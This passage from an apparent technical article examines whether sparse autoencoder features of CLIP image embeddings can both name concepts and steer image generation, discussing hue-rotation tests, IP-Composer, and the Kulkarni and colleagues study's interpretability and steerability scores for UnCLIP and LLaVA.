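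These figures suggest that many features have similar meanings as detectors and as edits. But Gemini labelled each feature using both the icon and the activating images, so the label was not a prediction of the edit's effect. The icons also used 7.5 times the highest activation in the data, which may make even a minor effect obvious. One reader who tried the public demo found that feature edits quickly gave the model inputs unlike its training data and spoiled its images. Another pointed out that the 88% reconstruction figure means little without the number of features active at once, which the article doesn't give.

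### Whether an edit transfers between pictures

An icon shows what a feature does to one picture. For an edit to be meaningful, it also has to work on others, and there is less evidence of this for image embeddings than for text. *StyleComposer* (2026) tested it with colour. The method rotates the hues of a picture in 15-degree steps, from 15 to 345 degrees, and measures how CLIP's vector moves:

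$$d=\frac{e(I')-e(I)}{\lVert e(I')-e(I)\rVert},$$

where $I$ is the original and $I'$ the recoloured picture. The same rotation moved the vector in different directions for different scenes, such as a lighthouse and a cat by a window. The paper's explanation is that CLIP's vector describes content and appearance together.

That may be right, but rotating the hue is a hard test. A rotation of 120 degrees turns red into green and green into blue, so the change depends on the colours in the picture. The test could miss a direction for "bluer" even if one exists. Turning a red object blue in many scenes would be a fairer test.

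Other methods don't rely on a single direction. *IP-Composer* (2025) uses text to find a subspace of CLIP's image vectors for each concept, then takes the details within that subspace from a reference picture. It works with IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a text-to-image model take a picture as a condition. According to *Piece it Together* (2025), CLIP's image vectors represent distinctive patterns poorly and don't keep attributes separate. It instead uses a richer representation from inside a later version of IP-Adapter, which reproduces pictures much more accurately. These choices suggest that image vectors are useful for control, but that one direction per attribute is often too simple.

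### Features that are easy to name but hard to use

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compares naming and steering on a larger scale. One of its dictionaries supplies features to UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that generates images from CLIP image embeddings. The researchers score each of this dictionary's 65,536 features for interpretability and steerability. A feature is interpretable if it is active for the same images that CLIP associates with some word. It is steerable if turning it up produces an image similar to the 16 photographs that activate it most, as measured by the vision network DINOv2.

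| UnCLIP features | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 30.8% | 42.8% |
| Above-average interpretability | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Only 11.9% of the features were above average on both scores, less than the 14.4% expected if the scores were unrelated. Among the more interpretable features, 45% were steerable, compared with 58% of the others, so features with clear names were no more likely to be useful for editing. The 11.9% is not directly comparable with Daujotas's 88%, because "above average" is a relative standard and a human rater may accept an edit that scores below average.

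A dictionary can also lack the feature someone wants. A similar dictionary covered 96% of a set of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore delete the features with the lowest combined scores, leaving about 30,000, and add new ones for concepts the user lists. Training encourages each new feature to activate when CLIP detects its concept and to make that concept detectable in the reconstructed vector.

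For UnCLIP, this raised interpretability scores by an average of 34% but steerability scores by only 2%. Steerability rose from 0.642 to 0.659 with all other features set to zero, and from 0.654 to 0.664 when the other features came from a blank white image. Some of that small gain may come from deleting weak features, which raises the average without improving the remaining features. The researchers separated the effect of deleting old features from that of adding new ones only for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. There, the new features scored 0.231 for steerability, above the original average of 0.198 but below the 0.263 of the old features they kept.

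The training never used images from UnCLIP, which may explain why the new features were better at describing pictures than at changing them. Kulkarni and colleagues also compared 1,329 concepts that had features in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions. The correlation between a concept's steerability in the two models was 0.06, so success at steering LLaVA with a concept barely predicts whether the same concept will work in UnCLIP. The two models use different versions of CLIP and take their vectors from different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model that receives the embedding.
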